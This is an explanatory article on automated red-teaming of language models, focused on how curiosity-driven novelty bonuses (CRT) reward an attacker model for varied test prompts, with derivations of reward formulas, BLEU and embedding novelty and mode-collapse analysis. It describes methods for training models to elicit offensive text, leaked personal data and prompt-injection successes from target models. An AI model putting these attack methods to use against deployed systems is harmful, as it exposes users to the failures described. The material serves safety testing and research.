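# Novelty bonuses in curiosity-driven automated red-teaming of language models

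## Training one language model to find another's failures

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults before outsiders do. For a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, this involves writing prompts to draw out bad responses, such as an insult, a stranger's phone number, or help with a crime. In automated red-teaming, a second language model writes the prompts. Developers reward the second model whenever a prompt works, but with that reward alone, it tends to settle on a few prompts and repeat them. A novelty bonus is an extra reward for prompts unlike the ones it has already written. Developers hope the bonus will reveal more kinds of failure, but it might also produce the same failure in more varied wording, and these outcomes are hard to tell apart.

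The attacker model, also called the red-team model, writes prompts to test the target model. Each of these prompts is a test prompt. Papers also call the target model the victim, the defender or the blue team.

### From human testers to trained attackers

People were the first to search language models for failures, and they still do. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic released 38,961 attacks on models of up to 52 billion parameters with their 2022 paper, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. They found that models trained on human feedback became harder to break as they grew, so each further failure presumably takes a human tester more effort to find.

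The main argument for automation is the cost of writing tests by hand. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) argued that this cost limits the number and variety of tests, and that the resulting gaps matter. They gave the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse, but not all. Microsoft withdrew Tay after users exploited a kind it had missed and provoked the chatbot into sending racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers.

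Other ways to protect users each have a drawback. A developer could filter the model's responses after release, but Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) point out in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models* that the model may have to generate many responses before one passes the filter, and perhaps none will. (Later work on novelty bonuses builds on their method, CRT.) A developer could also run a fixed benchmark, but Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) note in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* that training can push benchmark scores to their ceiling while other failures remain. An attacker model can adapt to the particular model it is testing.

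None of these researchers proposes doing without human testers, and there is some evidence that people and models find different failures. Perez and colleagues listed the hundred noun phrases most likely to mark a response as offensive, and 37 of them never occurred in a dataset of conversations that paid testers had written to provoke chatbots. The testers' questions were also more often offensive themselves, at 36 percent compared with at most 19 percent for the attacker models.

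*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained with about as much computation as it spends on reinforcement learning for a production model. The attacker specialises in prompt injection, which hides instructions in material that the target reads while doing a task, such as a web page or an email. On scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection challenge, it succeeded more often than the human red-teamers had, though the OpenAI team says humans may still think of kinds of attack that it does not.

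### Once round the training loop

Perez and colleagues originated the reinforcement-learning version of the method. In their basic procedure, the attacker writes test prompts, the target answers them, and a judge scores the answers. The judge is a classifier or another model that estimates whether an answer is a failure. The reinforcement-learning version then trains the attacker by trial and reward, using the judge's scores as the rewards.

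The attacker received a one-line prompt introducing a list of questions to ask someone, and it wrote a question. The target, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, replied. A much smaller classifier, trained on conversations labeled for offensiveness, estimated the probability that the reply was offensive. The learning algorithm turned that probability into a reward and adjusted the attacker's weights to make high-scoring questions more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The attacker then wrote a new batch of questions.

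The loop doesn't need access to the target's internals, so it works on any model that a tester can query. The judge can be almost anything that returns a score. A few lines of code are enough to detect leaked social security numbers. Padmakumar and colleagues used a language model as judge, with a scoring rubric that another language model had written for each goal. They gave a low reward for output that contained no usable prompt, a slightly higher one for a well-formed prompt that failed, and a high one for success.

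The judge also limits what the attacker can learn to find, because the attacker gets no reward for a failure that the judge misses. Perez and colleagues observe, for example, that a classifier for hate speech does not detect misinformation.

Researchers usually measure an attacker's performance by its attack success rate, the share of test prompts whose responses the judge counts as failures. When Perez and colleagues sampled half a million questions from an untrained attacker, the rate was 3.7 percent, or 18,444 failures. Training the attacker with reinforcement learning raised the rate above 40 percent.

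Some papers use the same name for a different quantity. In one experiment, Wallace and colleagues count the share of test scenarios in which at least one of several attempts succeeds. An attacker that succeeds on 3.7 percent of its prompts would succeed in about 98 percent of scenarios if it made a hundred independent attempts at each.

### The basic objective

In the notation of Hong and colleagues, training looks for the attacker $\pi$ that achieves

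$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,R(y) - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid z)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid z)\big)\big], \qquad z\sim\mathcal{D},\;\; x\sim\pi(\cdot\mid z),\;\; y\sim p(\cdot\mid x).$$

Here $z$ is an instruction drawn from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and given to the attacker. The attacker responds with a test prompt $x$, the target $p$ responds to $x$ with $y$, and $R(y)$ is the judge's score for $y$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over these random draws. In the KL penalty, $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the attacker before training, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight.

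The penalty is easier to picture for one prompt at a time, which is how Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DiveR-CT*, write it. Each test prompt costs the attacker

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(x\mid z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x\mid z)},$$

and the average of this cost over the attacker's own prompts is the penalty in the objective. A prompt that training has made a hundred times more probable costs about $4.6\beta$. A prompt whose probability has not changed costs nothing.

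Hong and colleagues describe the penalty as a way to keep test prompts close to natural language. Perez and colleagues wanted it to stop the attacker from collapsing onto a single high-reward prompt. They weighted the penalty by $\alpha$ and the reinforcement-learning loss by $1-\alpha$, added the two, and tried values of $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.4. At 0.4, the attacker's questions were about as effective and as varied as those of the paid testers. At 0.3, the attack success rate passed 40 percent, but most of the questions contained the same word.

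So $\beta$ (or $\alpha$) trades success against variety indirectly, through a penalty that compares the attacker with a reference model. Neither the penalty nor the judge compares a test prompt with earlier ones, so the judge gives a working prompt as high a score on its thousandth appearance as on its first. Hong and colleagues identify this missing comparison as one of two causes of repetitive output. The other is that maximising reward favours a few reliable prompts to begin with.

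### PPO and GRPO

The objective can be maximised with different algorithms. Perez and colleagues used one called advantage actor-critic, and later papers repeatedly use two newer ones.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a value function to predict the reward. PPO makes an output more probable when its reward exceeds the prediction, and the difference between the two is called the advantage. To keep each update small, PPO removes the incentive to change an output's probability by more than a set fraction of its previous value, such as 20 percent. Users can add an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading probability over many outputs and requires no record of what it has produced before.

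*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the value function. The model produces a group of outputs for the same instruction, and each output's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. GRPO also moves the KL penalty from the reward to the loss, so the penalty does not affect the comparison within the group. If every output in a group succeeds, or every one fails, all the advantages are zero. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that only the KL term then changes the model.

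### Why one failure is not enough

Defenders have to stop every prompt that works, but an outside attacker needs only one. Perez and colleagues call this the offense-defense asymmetry, and it is the main reason a tester who finds the same failure a thousand times helps the developers little.

A repair for one kind of failure may not fix another. Some of the target's offensive replies repeated a joke about dyslexic people that occurred 546 times in its training text. A developer could delete the joke from that text, but this would not stop the target from giving out real phone numbers.

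Variety should also matter when developers use the prompts for safety tuning, which trains the target further to refuse or answer safely. Wallace and colleagues warn that a model can quickly overfit to the attack patterns in a limited dataset and stay vulnerable to attackers who adapt. Zhao and colleagues argue that if the set of prompts is broad enough, new attacks will fall between known ones, so the target won't have to extrapolate to unfamiliar ones. This is plausible, but a set of prompts can be broad in ways that have little to do with the target's weaknesses.

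### Diversity and coverage

Diversity is how much the prompts in a set differ from one another on a stated measure. Coverage, which is easily confused with diversity, is how much of the full range of the target's failures the prompts reach.

Ten test prompts on subjects as different as football, tax returns and a wedding speech might have hardly a phrase in common, yet all get the chatbot to swear. A measure of text similarity would rate the set as highly diverse, but it would expose only one of the five kinds of failure that DeepMind (2022) listed when it summarised the work of Perez and colleagues: offensive language, leaked training data, contact details of real people, unfair treatment of some groups, and harms that emerge only over a long conversation. Padmakumar and colleagues worry about this case, in which an attacker learns to elicit only profanity although its judge can detect other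 failures too.

Conversely, a small change of wording can reach a separate failure. Perez and colleagues searched for four kinds of personal information by swapping one phrase in the attacker's instruction. The target produced phone numbers in 3,206 replies, email addresses in 11,683 and social security numbers in 1,006, though most of the social security numbers that also occurred in its training data looked fake. It produced one home address, which seemed to be made up.

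Coverage would be a better measure, but no one can measure it. Zhao and colleagues formally define what the search is looking for as the set of all natural-language strings that make the target model give a response meeting fixed criteria for being unsafe. In practice, this usually means that the response scores past some threshold on a safety classifier.

Nobody can list this set for a real model, so nobody can calculate what percentage of it a search has covered. Most studies instead measure the diversity of the prompts they found and infer coverage from that. This inference assumes that dissimilar prompts expose dissimilar failures, but the football and wedding prompts are a counterexample.

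A few recent projects measure coverage against a list fixed in advance. *AutoRedClaw* (2026), which tests AI agents (models that act through software tools), counts how many combinations of risk category and attack strategy its successful prompts have filled. *AutoPI* (2026) works through a catalogue of injection techniques and measures coverage against it. Fixing the list makes scores comparable between runs, but a kind of failure that the designers did not think of is not on the list and cannot raise the score.

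### Where the idea of a curiosity reward came from

A novelty bonus is only one way to push an attacker towards variety. Wallace and colleagues reward their attacker for valid, successful attacks and get variety by training it against many targets that are robust to different things. In preliminary experiments with a single target, the attacker often narrowed to one class of attack, whereas training against many led it to look for each target's particular weakness. CRT instead changes the reward by adding a novelty bonus, an idea much older than language models.

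In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) described rewarding a learning system for reaching situations that its internal model of the world predicted badly. The reward faded as the predictions improved, until the system grew "bored" and moved on. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) used prediction-error rewards to train neural networks on video games that gave points rarely or never. They distinguished these rewards from a second family of curiosity rewards, given for reaching novel states.

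Hong and colleagues used the novelty version, with test prompts as the "states". A prompt counts as novel when it is unlike those in the history, which contains everything the attacker has written so far in training.

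## How the novelty bonus is computed

CRT keeps the judge's score and the KL penalty from the basic objective. It adds two novelty bonuses, one for new wording and one for new meaning, and an entropy bonus. When the target is a model that follows instructions, as chatbots do, there is also a penalty for gibberish. Written out in full, the objective of Hong and colleagues is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,R(y) - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid z)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid z)\big) - \lambda_E \log \pi(x\mid z) + \lambda_B B_{\text{SelfBLEU}}(x) + \lambda_C B_{\text{Cos}}(x) + G(x)\big],$$

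where $z$ is again the instruction to the attacker, $x$ the test prompt and $y$ the target's response.

| Term | What it does | Weight | Uses the history? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's score, $R(y)$ | rewards responses that count as failures | 1 | no |
| KL penalty | penalises drift from the reference model | $\beta = 0.001$ | no |
| Entropy bonus | rewards spreading probability over many prompts | $\lambda_E = 0.01$ | no |
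| N-gram novelty, $B_{\text{SelfBLEU}}(x)$ | rewards new wording | $\lambda_B = 1.0$ | yes |
| Embedding novelty, $B_{\text{Cos}}(x)$ | rewards new meaning | $\lambda_C = 1.0$ | yes |
| Gibberish penalty, $G(x)$ | penalises unnatural text | 1 | no |

The KL penalty and the entropy bonus are small at these weights. If training makes a prompt a hundred times more probable, its KL penalty is $4.6\beta$, or 0.0046, and its entropy bonus falls by 0.046, whereas the judge's score can vary by as much as 1. The novelty bonuses have the same weight as the judge's score, so they can compete with it. Hong and colleagues used the same weights in every experiment, but they acknowledge that the best values may depend on the model or task, and that novelty can dominate training if its weight is too high.

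Only $R(y)$ depends on the target's response. The novelty bonuses depend on the prompt alone, so the attacker can earn them with a prompt that fails.

### Why the entropy bonus has no memory

The entropy bonus counteracts the tendency of reward maximisation to favour a few reliable prompts. It adds $-0.01\log\pi(x\mid z)$ to the reward for each prompt, which is zero for a prompt the attacker was certain to write and about 0.14 for one it had a one-in-a-million chance of writing.

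The entropy bonus favours a uniform distribution over everything the attacker could write, so it partly works against the KL penalty, which favours output like the reference model's. Hong and colleagues want the attacker to have some freedom to depart from the reference model, because that model may be bad at red-teaming.

A random attacker can still repeat itself, though. If it chooses evenly among four prompts, its entropy bonus averages $0.01\log 4$, or about 0.014. After a thousand draws it has written each prompt about 250 times, and the bonus is still 0.014. The attacker could raise the bonus by spreading its choices over more prompts, but the calculation uses only its current probabilities and ignores which prompts it has already written.

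Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CALM*, describe the same distinction in reinforcement learning terms. "Knowledge-based" bonuses use all of an agent's past experience, while "data-based" bonuses use only samples from its latest version. CRT's novelty bonuses are knowledge-based, whereas an entropy bonus needs only the latest version. Hong and colleagues found that the entropy bonus added little diversity on its own, as one would expect if remembering past experience matters.

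### What the history contains

The history includes both failed and successful prompts, so it grows to about 40,000 prompts in Hong and colleagues' instruction-following runs and about 100,000 in their text-continuation runs. In the latter, the attacker adds words to the opening of a film review and the target continues the text.

Because the history keeps growing, a prompt that earns a large bonus in the first batch may earn a small one by the hundredth. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), who reimplemented CRT and four other methods in *RedRFT*, warn that the bonuses recorded during training are therefore a poor measure of diversity. They recalculate diversity against the final history instead.

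The attacker is a language model that writes a prompt one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), and in their version it receives the embedding bonus only at the last token. The bonus therefore measures the novelty of the whole prompt, and the learning algorithm has to work out which word choices led to it. *CALM* uses a different bonus, which the attacker receives at every token.

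### New wording: n-grams and SelfBLEU

An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words. Suppose the history contains only the question "what is the difference between a cat and a dog". Its ten words form nine 2-grams, or word pairs, from "what is" to "a dog". If the attacker changes "dog" to "horse", the only new pair is "a horse", so 8 of the 9 pairs are already in the history. If it instead writes "explain how a cat differs from a dog", only 2 of the 7 pairs, "a cat" and "a dog", are already in the history. The second version is much newer by this count, although it means almost the same as the original question.

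BLEU turns such counts into a score from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap). Papineni and colleagues devised it in 2002 to grade machine translations by comparing them with reference translations. In CRT, the prompts in the history are the references. The calculation has three steps:

1. For each length of n-gram, find the share of the new prompt's n-grams that also occur in a reference. Implementations such as PaddleNLP's cap the number of matches, so a prompt cannot get three matches by repeating a word that the reference contains once.
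2. Combine the shares by taking their geometric mean. BLEU-2 combines single words and pairs, BLEU-3 adds runs of three, and so on. In NLTK's *BLEU Score* module, for example, BLEU-5 gives each of the five lengths a weight of one fifth.
3. Reduce the score if the prompt is shorter than the reference. An eight-word prompt against a ten-word reference has its score multiplied by $e^{1-10/8}$, or about 0.78.

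These are the matches for the two new questions:

| Length of run | "what is the difference between a cat and a horse" | "explain how a cat differs from a dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 9 of 10 | 4 of 8 |
| 2 words | 8 of 9 | 2 of 7 |
| 3 words | 7 of 8 | 0 of 6 |
| 4 words | 6 of 7 | 0 of 5 |
| 5 words | 5 of 6 | 0 of 4 |

For the horse question, BLEU-2 is $\sqrt{9/10 \times 8/9}$, or 0.89, and BLEU-3 to BLEU-5 are nearly as high. For the rephrased question, BLEU-2 is $0.78\sqrt{4/8 \times 2/7}$, or 0.29, and BLEU-3 to BLEU-5 are all zero. (Some implementations replace zeros with small positive numbers.) Zhao and colleagues, who reimplemented CRT, average BLEU-2 to BLEU-5, which gives 0.88 for the horse question and 0.07 for the rephrased one.

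The bonus is the negative of this similarity, so the two questions receive −0.88 and −0.07. Zhao and colleagues also write it as one minus BLEU, which adds 1 to every prompt's reward and leaves the gap between prompts unchanged. In both versions, the rephrased question scores 0.81 higher. At a weight of 1.0, rewording the same question therefore gains the attacker most of the reward it would get from turning a complete failure into a certain success.

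The term can also undervalue small changes. Asking for an email address instead of a phone number can expose a separate leak, but an n-gram measure would rate two test prompts that differ only in that phrase as almost identical.

The "Self" in SelfBLEU means that the references are the model's own output. Zhu and colleagues introduced SelfBLEU in 2018 to measure a whole set of sentences by comparing each one with all the others and averaging the results. *TensorBLEU* (2025) explains that an average over a batch gives only a weak training signal, whereas reinforcement learning needs a reward for each output. CRT therefore scores each new prompt separately against the history.

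When there are many references, a question's matches can come from different ones. Suppose the history also contains "what is the difference between a truck and a horse". Every run of three words in the cat-and-horse question now appears somewhere in the history, even though the attacker has never asked that question. A template therefore loses its value quickly. Once the attacker has filled in the blanks with enough animals and vehicles, almost any new combination scores close to a repeat, so the attacker has to phrase its questions another way. This is probably the n-gram term's most useful effect.

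However, comparing each prompt with all earlier ones can take a lot of computation. By the end of a 40,000-prompt run, computing the bonus means comparing each new prompt with tens of thousands of others. *TensorBLEU* notes that a slow metric running on a CPU can take up most of the training time.

### New meaning: sentence embeddings

The second novelty bonus is meant to catch rephrasings. A sentence embedding model converts a sentence into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and its training gives sentences with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The usual way to compare two vectors $u$ and $v$ is cosine similarity:

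$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching entries, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the numerator is 24 and each length is 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. The similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles, and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Real embeddings have many more entries. The small public model that Zhao and colleagues used, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, represents each sentence with 384 numbers.

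CRT compares the new prompt's embedding with those in the history and rewards low similarity. A good embedding model should place "explain how a cat differs from a dog" very close to the original question, so the rephrasing gets little reward from this term despite its high n-gram bonus. The horse question should also be close, though perhaps a little further away. A question about descaling a kettle would score high on both terms.

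Cosine similarity correlates with similarity of meaning, but in red-teaming a prompt's subject may matter less than how the prompt works. The embedding term may reward two prompts on unrelated subjects as new even when both use the same trick or expose the same failure, as the football and wedding prompts do.

### A sum or an average?

There is some doubt about exactly what Hong and colleagues computed. If $u$ is the new prompt's embedding and $v_1,\dots,v_N$ are the embeddings of the $N$ prompts in the history, the embedding bonus they print amounts to

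$$-\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{u\cdot v_i}{\|u\|^2\,\|v_i\|^2}.$$

Apart from the minus sign, this differs from an average cosine similarity in two ways.

Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the vectors' lengths, but the formula divides it by the squares of those lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), this would reduce the similarity from 0.96 to about 0.04. In practice the squaring may not matter, because all-MiniLM-L6-v2 produces vectors of length one.

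The sum is a bigger problem. If the history contains 40,000 prompts and a new prompt has an average similarity of 0.2 to them, the printed formula gives −8,000. A rise in average similarity from 0.20 to 0.21 would lower the bonus by another 400, while the judge's score never exceeds 1, so whether a prompt worked would have almost no effect on the attacker's reward.

That is hard to reconcile with the appendix, where Hong and colleagues suggest that a weight of 1.0 works best because both novelty terms lie between 0 and 1, like the judge's score. A sum over thousands of prompts would not stay in that range. A negated average would lie between −1 and 1, which is about the right scale, and adding a constant could shift it without changing which prompts get larger bonuses.

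Later descriptions differ. Zhao and colleagues describe CRT's bonus as an average over the whole history, with ordinary lengths. *RedRFT* describes it as a sum over prompts sampled from the history. The average seems most likely because it fits both the appendix and the weight of 1.0, but the published descriptions do not confirm it.

The n-gram formula has a milder version of the same problem. Hong and colleagues describe it as an average over different values of $n$, but the formula they give is a sum. With four values of $n$, a sum would increase the rephrased question's lead from 0.81 to about 3.2.

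Whether CRT penalises repetition also depends on the form of the novelty term. MIT's *A faster, better way to prevent an AI chatbot from giving toxic responses* says that the attacker earns no curiosity reward for reproducing a prompt it has already seen. This is right for the n-gram term, because a single identical reference raises BLEU to 1, but not generally for an average over embeddings. If a prompt is unlike nearly everything in a large history, so is a copy of it, and the one exact match hardly changes the average. Zhao and colleagues therefore compare each prompt only with its nearest neighbours in the history.

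### The gibberish penalty

Nonsense easily earns an n-gram bonus, because a random string of words contains few sequences that appeared in earlier prompts. The entropy bonus also favours unlikely text. The KL penalty should discourage nonsense, but it is only about 0.014 even for a prompt that is a million times more probable under the attacker than under the reference model.

In the instruction-following experiments, Hong and colleagues wanted test prompts that a user might plausibly type, so they added

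$$G(x) = -P(x \text{ is gibberish}).$$

The probability comes from a public classifier with four categories: noise (random characters), word salad (real words in no sensible order), mild gibberish (badly ungrammatical sentences) and clean text. Hong and colleagues added the same penalty when training the attacker without novelty bonuses, and they report that all the methods learned to avoid gibberish easily.

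Text can pass this classifier's gibberish check and still read unnaturally. Zhao and colleagues trained their version of CRT with the penalty, but the sample prompts they print still contain long hyphenated compounds and words run together. If the BLEU code splits text only at spaces, each invented compound counts as a new word, and so every sequence of words containing it is also new. The classifier may not have penalised these compounds enough to stop the attacker from using them as an easy source of novelty.

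## What the mathematics of the reward predicts

CRT's reward is a sum, so an attacker can offset a loss on one term with a gain on another. How much variety the reward encourages depends on how large a gain is needed to offset a given loss. Simple calculus gives these exchange rates exactly for a history that has stopped growing, but real histories keep growing, and this matters a great deal.

### The best policy for a fixed history

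For one instruction, let $R(x)$ be the judge's score for test prompt $x$, averaged over the target's possible responses. Let $B(x)$ be whatever CRT adds for the prompt itself, which is mainly the two novelty bonuses. With $\beta$ for the KL weight and $\lambda$ for the entropy weight, an attacker that writes each prompt with probability $\pi(x)$ has an expected reward of

$$\sum_x \pi(x)\big[R(x)+B(x)\big]-\beta\sum_x\pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}-\lambda\sum_x\pi(x)\log\pi(x).$$

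The last two terms are more alike than they look. As *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (2017) points out, an entropy bonus is a KL penalty whose reference is the uniform distribution, give or take a constant. Conversely, *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) splits a KL penalty into an entropy bonus and a reward for prompts that are probable under the reference model. Both terms therefore contain $\log\pi(x)$, and their weights add:

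$$\sum_x \pi(x)\big[R(x)+B(x)+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)-(\beta+\lambda)\log\pi(x)\big].$$

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each $\pi(x)$ is zero. The probabilities must also sum to 1, which brings in a multiplier $\nu$:

$$R(x)+B(x)+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)-(\beta+\lambda)\big(\log\pi(x)+1\big)-\nu=0.$$

Solving for $\pi(x)$ gives the best policy,

$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)^{\beta/(\beta+\lambda)}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{R(x)+B(x)}{\beta+\lambda}\right),$$

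where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. *FERPO* (2026) derives the same form for reinforcement learning in general.

Without the entropy bonus, the exponent on $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is 1. In slides for a course on training language models with human feedback, Lambert calls the result a "reward-tilted reference", meaning the reference model's distribution with extra weight on high-reward outputs. With CRT's weights of $\beta=0.001$ and $\lambda=0.01$, the exponent is 1/11, so the reference model has much less influence. If the reference model makes one prompt a million times as likely as another, and their total rewards are equal, the best policy produces the first only about 3.5 times as often.

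### The odds between two prompts

$Z$ cancels when the formula is applied to a pair of prompts. If the reference model gives both the same probability, the odds are

$$\frac{\pi^*(x_1)}{\pi^*(x_2)}=\exp\!\left(\frac{[R(x_1)+B(x_1)]-[R(x_2)+B(x_2)]}{\beta+\lambda}\right).$$

Suppose two prompts are equally novel and the judge scores them 0.95 and 0.90. A tester would presumably want both. But with $\beta=0.001$ and no entropy bonus, the odds favor the first by $e^{50}$, or about $5\times10^{21}$, to 1, so in practice the attacker would never write the second.

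GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, made this argument for language-model training in general. In their example, a reward gap of 0.1 at the same $\beta$ gives odds of $2.6\times10^{43}$ to 1. They argue that the objective's optimum is itself collapsed, so better optimisation would only bring the model closer to collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes from the same formula that the model cannot collapse, because every output keeps a nonzero probability. However, that probability can be as small as one in $5\times10^{21}$, which is too small for the output to appear in practice.

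The entropy bonus raises the divisor from 0.001 to 0.011, which cuts the odds to $e^{4.5}$, or about 94 to 1. It helps this much only because its weight is ten times the KL weight. Zhao and colleagues describe their settings as identical to CRT's but list an entropy weight of 0.001, which would make the odds 72 billion to 1.

A novelty bonus changes the odds more directly. If the 0.90 prompt is 0.05 more novel than the other, the totals are equal and the attacker writes both equally often. If it is 0.10 more novel, the attacker writes it 94 times as often as the other. Small differences in novelty are therefore enough to reverse the odds, and the differences in CRT can be large. In the cat-and-dog example, rewording the question gained 0.81 in novelty, about sixteen times the 0.05 gap between these two prompts.

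When two prompts have the same total reward, the trained policy gives more probability to the one that was more probable under the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues show that with a KL penalty alone, a prompt that starts out 15 times as probable as another with the same reward stays 15 times as probable, whatever the value of $\beta$. CRT's entropy bonus would reduce this ratio to about 1.3.

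GX-Chen and colleagues also propose a remedy that needs no history. They choose a threshold for a good output and adjust the rewards above it so that the formula gives all those outputs equal probability. For red-teaming, this would remove the preference for 0.95 over 0.90. It would help less with finding prompts the attacker has never written, because the adjustment applies only to outputs the attacker produces.

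### Why training falls short of the formula

These odds are for one individual prompt against another. If more than 94 prompts score 0.90 for every one that scores 0.95, the best policy still generates the lower-scoring prompts more often.

An attacker that chose uniformly among all twenty-token strings from a 50,000-token vocabulary would receive an entropy bonus of about 2.2 per string, more than twice the judge's highest score. The gibberish penalty subtracts at most 1. Taken literally, CRT's objective therefore comes close to making noise the best strategy. Yet Hong and colleagues' attackers easily learned to avoid gibberish, so they can't have been near the optimum.

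Hong and colleagues' tests of the entropy weight show another sign of this. Success and diversity stayed much the same for weights below 1.0, but under the formula, raising the weight from 0.01 to 0.1 should cut the odds in the example from 94 to 1 to less than 2 to 1, which should have a visible effect. The formula fits better at a weight of 1.0, where it makes a prompt certain to succeed only 2.7 times as probable as an equally novel failure, and success did fall considerably.

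Several things could keep training from reaching the optimum. The attacker learns only from prompts it writes, and Lambert notes that this biases training towards solutions near the starting model. It also writes only 40,000 to 100,000 prompts, too few to distinguish odds of a million to 1 from odds of $e^{50}$ to 1. Hong and colleagues trained only a small part of the attacker's network, and changing that part alone may not be enough to represent the ideal distribution.

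A model that falls short of the ideal distribution may produce little variety. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that when a model cannot represent that distribution and the KL weight is small, training will drift towards policies that produce almost a single output, because those are the high-reward policies the model can reach. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward itself creates the pressure to collapse, and that the KL penalty only counteracts it. Neither analysis includes a novelty bonus, but CRT also maximises an average reward with a small KL weight.

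The formula also treats $B$ as fixed, but in CRT, writing a prompt adds it to the history, so its novelty should fall. The attacker would then write the 0.95 prompt until its bonus had fallen by 0.05, and turn to the 0.90 prompt. Variety would come from this switching, even if the attacker strongly preferred one prompt at any given moment. How well this works depends on how quickly repetition lowers the bonus.

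### Why an average over the history stagnates

If the embedding bonus is an average over the whole history, repetition lowers it very slowly. Zhao and colleagues prove this for an attacker that writes a prompt and then a near-copy of it.

Let $\bar s$ be the first prompt's mean similarity to the $t$ prompts before it. The near-copy has a similarity of $1-\varepsilon$ to the first prompt, with $\varepsilon$ close to zero, and about the same similarity as the first prompt to everything else. Its own mean similarity is therefore

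$$\frac{t\bar s+(1-\varepsilon)}{t+1}=\bar s+\frac{1-\varepsilon-\bar s}{t+1}.$$

Since $\bar s$ lies between −1 and 1, the bonus can fall by at most $(2-\varepsilon)/(t+1)$, or roughly $2/(t+1)$, and can rise by at most $\varepsilon/(t+1)$.

If an outlier has a mean similarity of 0.30 to 1,000 earlier prompts, ten exact repeats raise that mean only to $(300+10)/1010$, or 0.307. If the other prompts in the history have a mean similarity of 0.50, the outlier and its near-copies still score as much more novel, so the attacker can keep generating them.

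Repeating a prompt lowers its odds less when the history is larger. With 1,000 prompts in the history, the loss of 0.007 from ten repeats would nearly halve the outlier's odds against a rival prompt at CRT's weights, enough to deter repetition. With 20,000, the same ten repeats would lower the odds by only 3 percent. To lose the 0.05 needed for a switch between the 0.95 and 0.90 prompts, the attacker would have to repeat the same prompt about 77 times with a history of 1,000 and about 1,540 times with a history of 20,000. The 1,540 repeats would fill about 24 batches at Zhao and colleagues' batch size of 64.

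Slowness isn't the only trouble with the average. For embeddings of length one, the mean similarity between a new prompt $u$ and the history is

$$\frac1t\sum_{i=1}^{t}u\cdot v_i=u\cdot\bar v,$$

where $\bar v$ is the average of all the earlier embeddings. The history affects the bonus only through this one vector. Imagine that half of the earlier prompts have the embedding (1, 0) and the other half (−1, 0). Their average is (0, 0), so every possible prompt gets the same bonus, and the five-hundredth copy of an old one earns as much as a prompt at (0, 1), where the attacker has never been.

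When the average is not zero, the most rewarding point is directly opposite it and moves only as fast as the average does. An attacker that follows this bonus should therefore move in one direction, and in Zhao and colleagues' plots, CRT's prompts do spread mostly in one direction.

### Comparing with the nearest neighbours

Zhao and colleagues' repair is to average over only the $k$ most similar prompts in the history:

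$$B_{\text{sem}}(x)=-\frac1k\sum_{x'\in\mathcal N_k(x)}\cos\big(\phi(x),\phi(x')\big).$$

Here $\phi$ is the embedding model and $\mathcal N_k(x)$ is the set of nearest neighbours. They use $k=16$.

Suppose a prompt's sixteen nearest neighbours all have a similarity of 0.5 to it. Each exact copy that the attacker writes displaces one of them, and after ten copies the mean similarity is

$$\frac{10\times1+6\times0.5}{16}\approx0.81.$$

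Two copies of a prompt lower the bonus by 0.05, whether the history contains 1,000 prompts or 100,000. After sixteen copies, the similarity is 1 and the bonus is at its minimum. The bonus now depends on how crowded the prompt's neighbourhood is, so the attacker has to keep finding prompts unlike its earlier ones.

With a smaller $k$, the bonus falls after fewer repetitions, but a single chance resemblance can decide it. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, in effect set $k$ to 1. Their attacker makes a sequence of attempts at the same goal, and each attempt after the first earns a bonus of 1 minus its similarity to the closest earlier attempt. They rescale the bonus within each batch because longer sequences offer more chances of a close match. A history that grows throughout training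 should likewise gradually lower the nearest-neighbour bonus for all prompts, though an equal reduction for every prompt would not change which ones the attacker prefers.

Discarding old prompts is another way to prevent stagnation. In their reimplementation of CRT, Beutel and colleagues compared each prompt only with those from the last ten batches. This keeps $t$ small, but an attacker could reuse a prompt after ten batches and earn the novelty bonus again.

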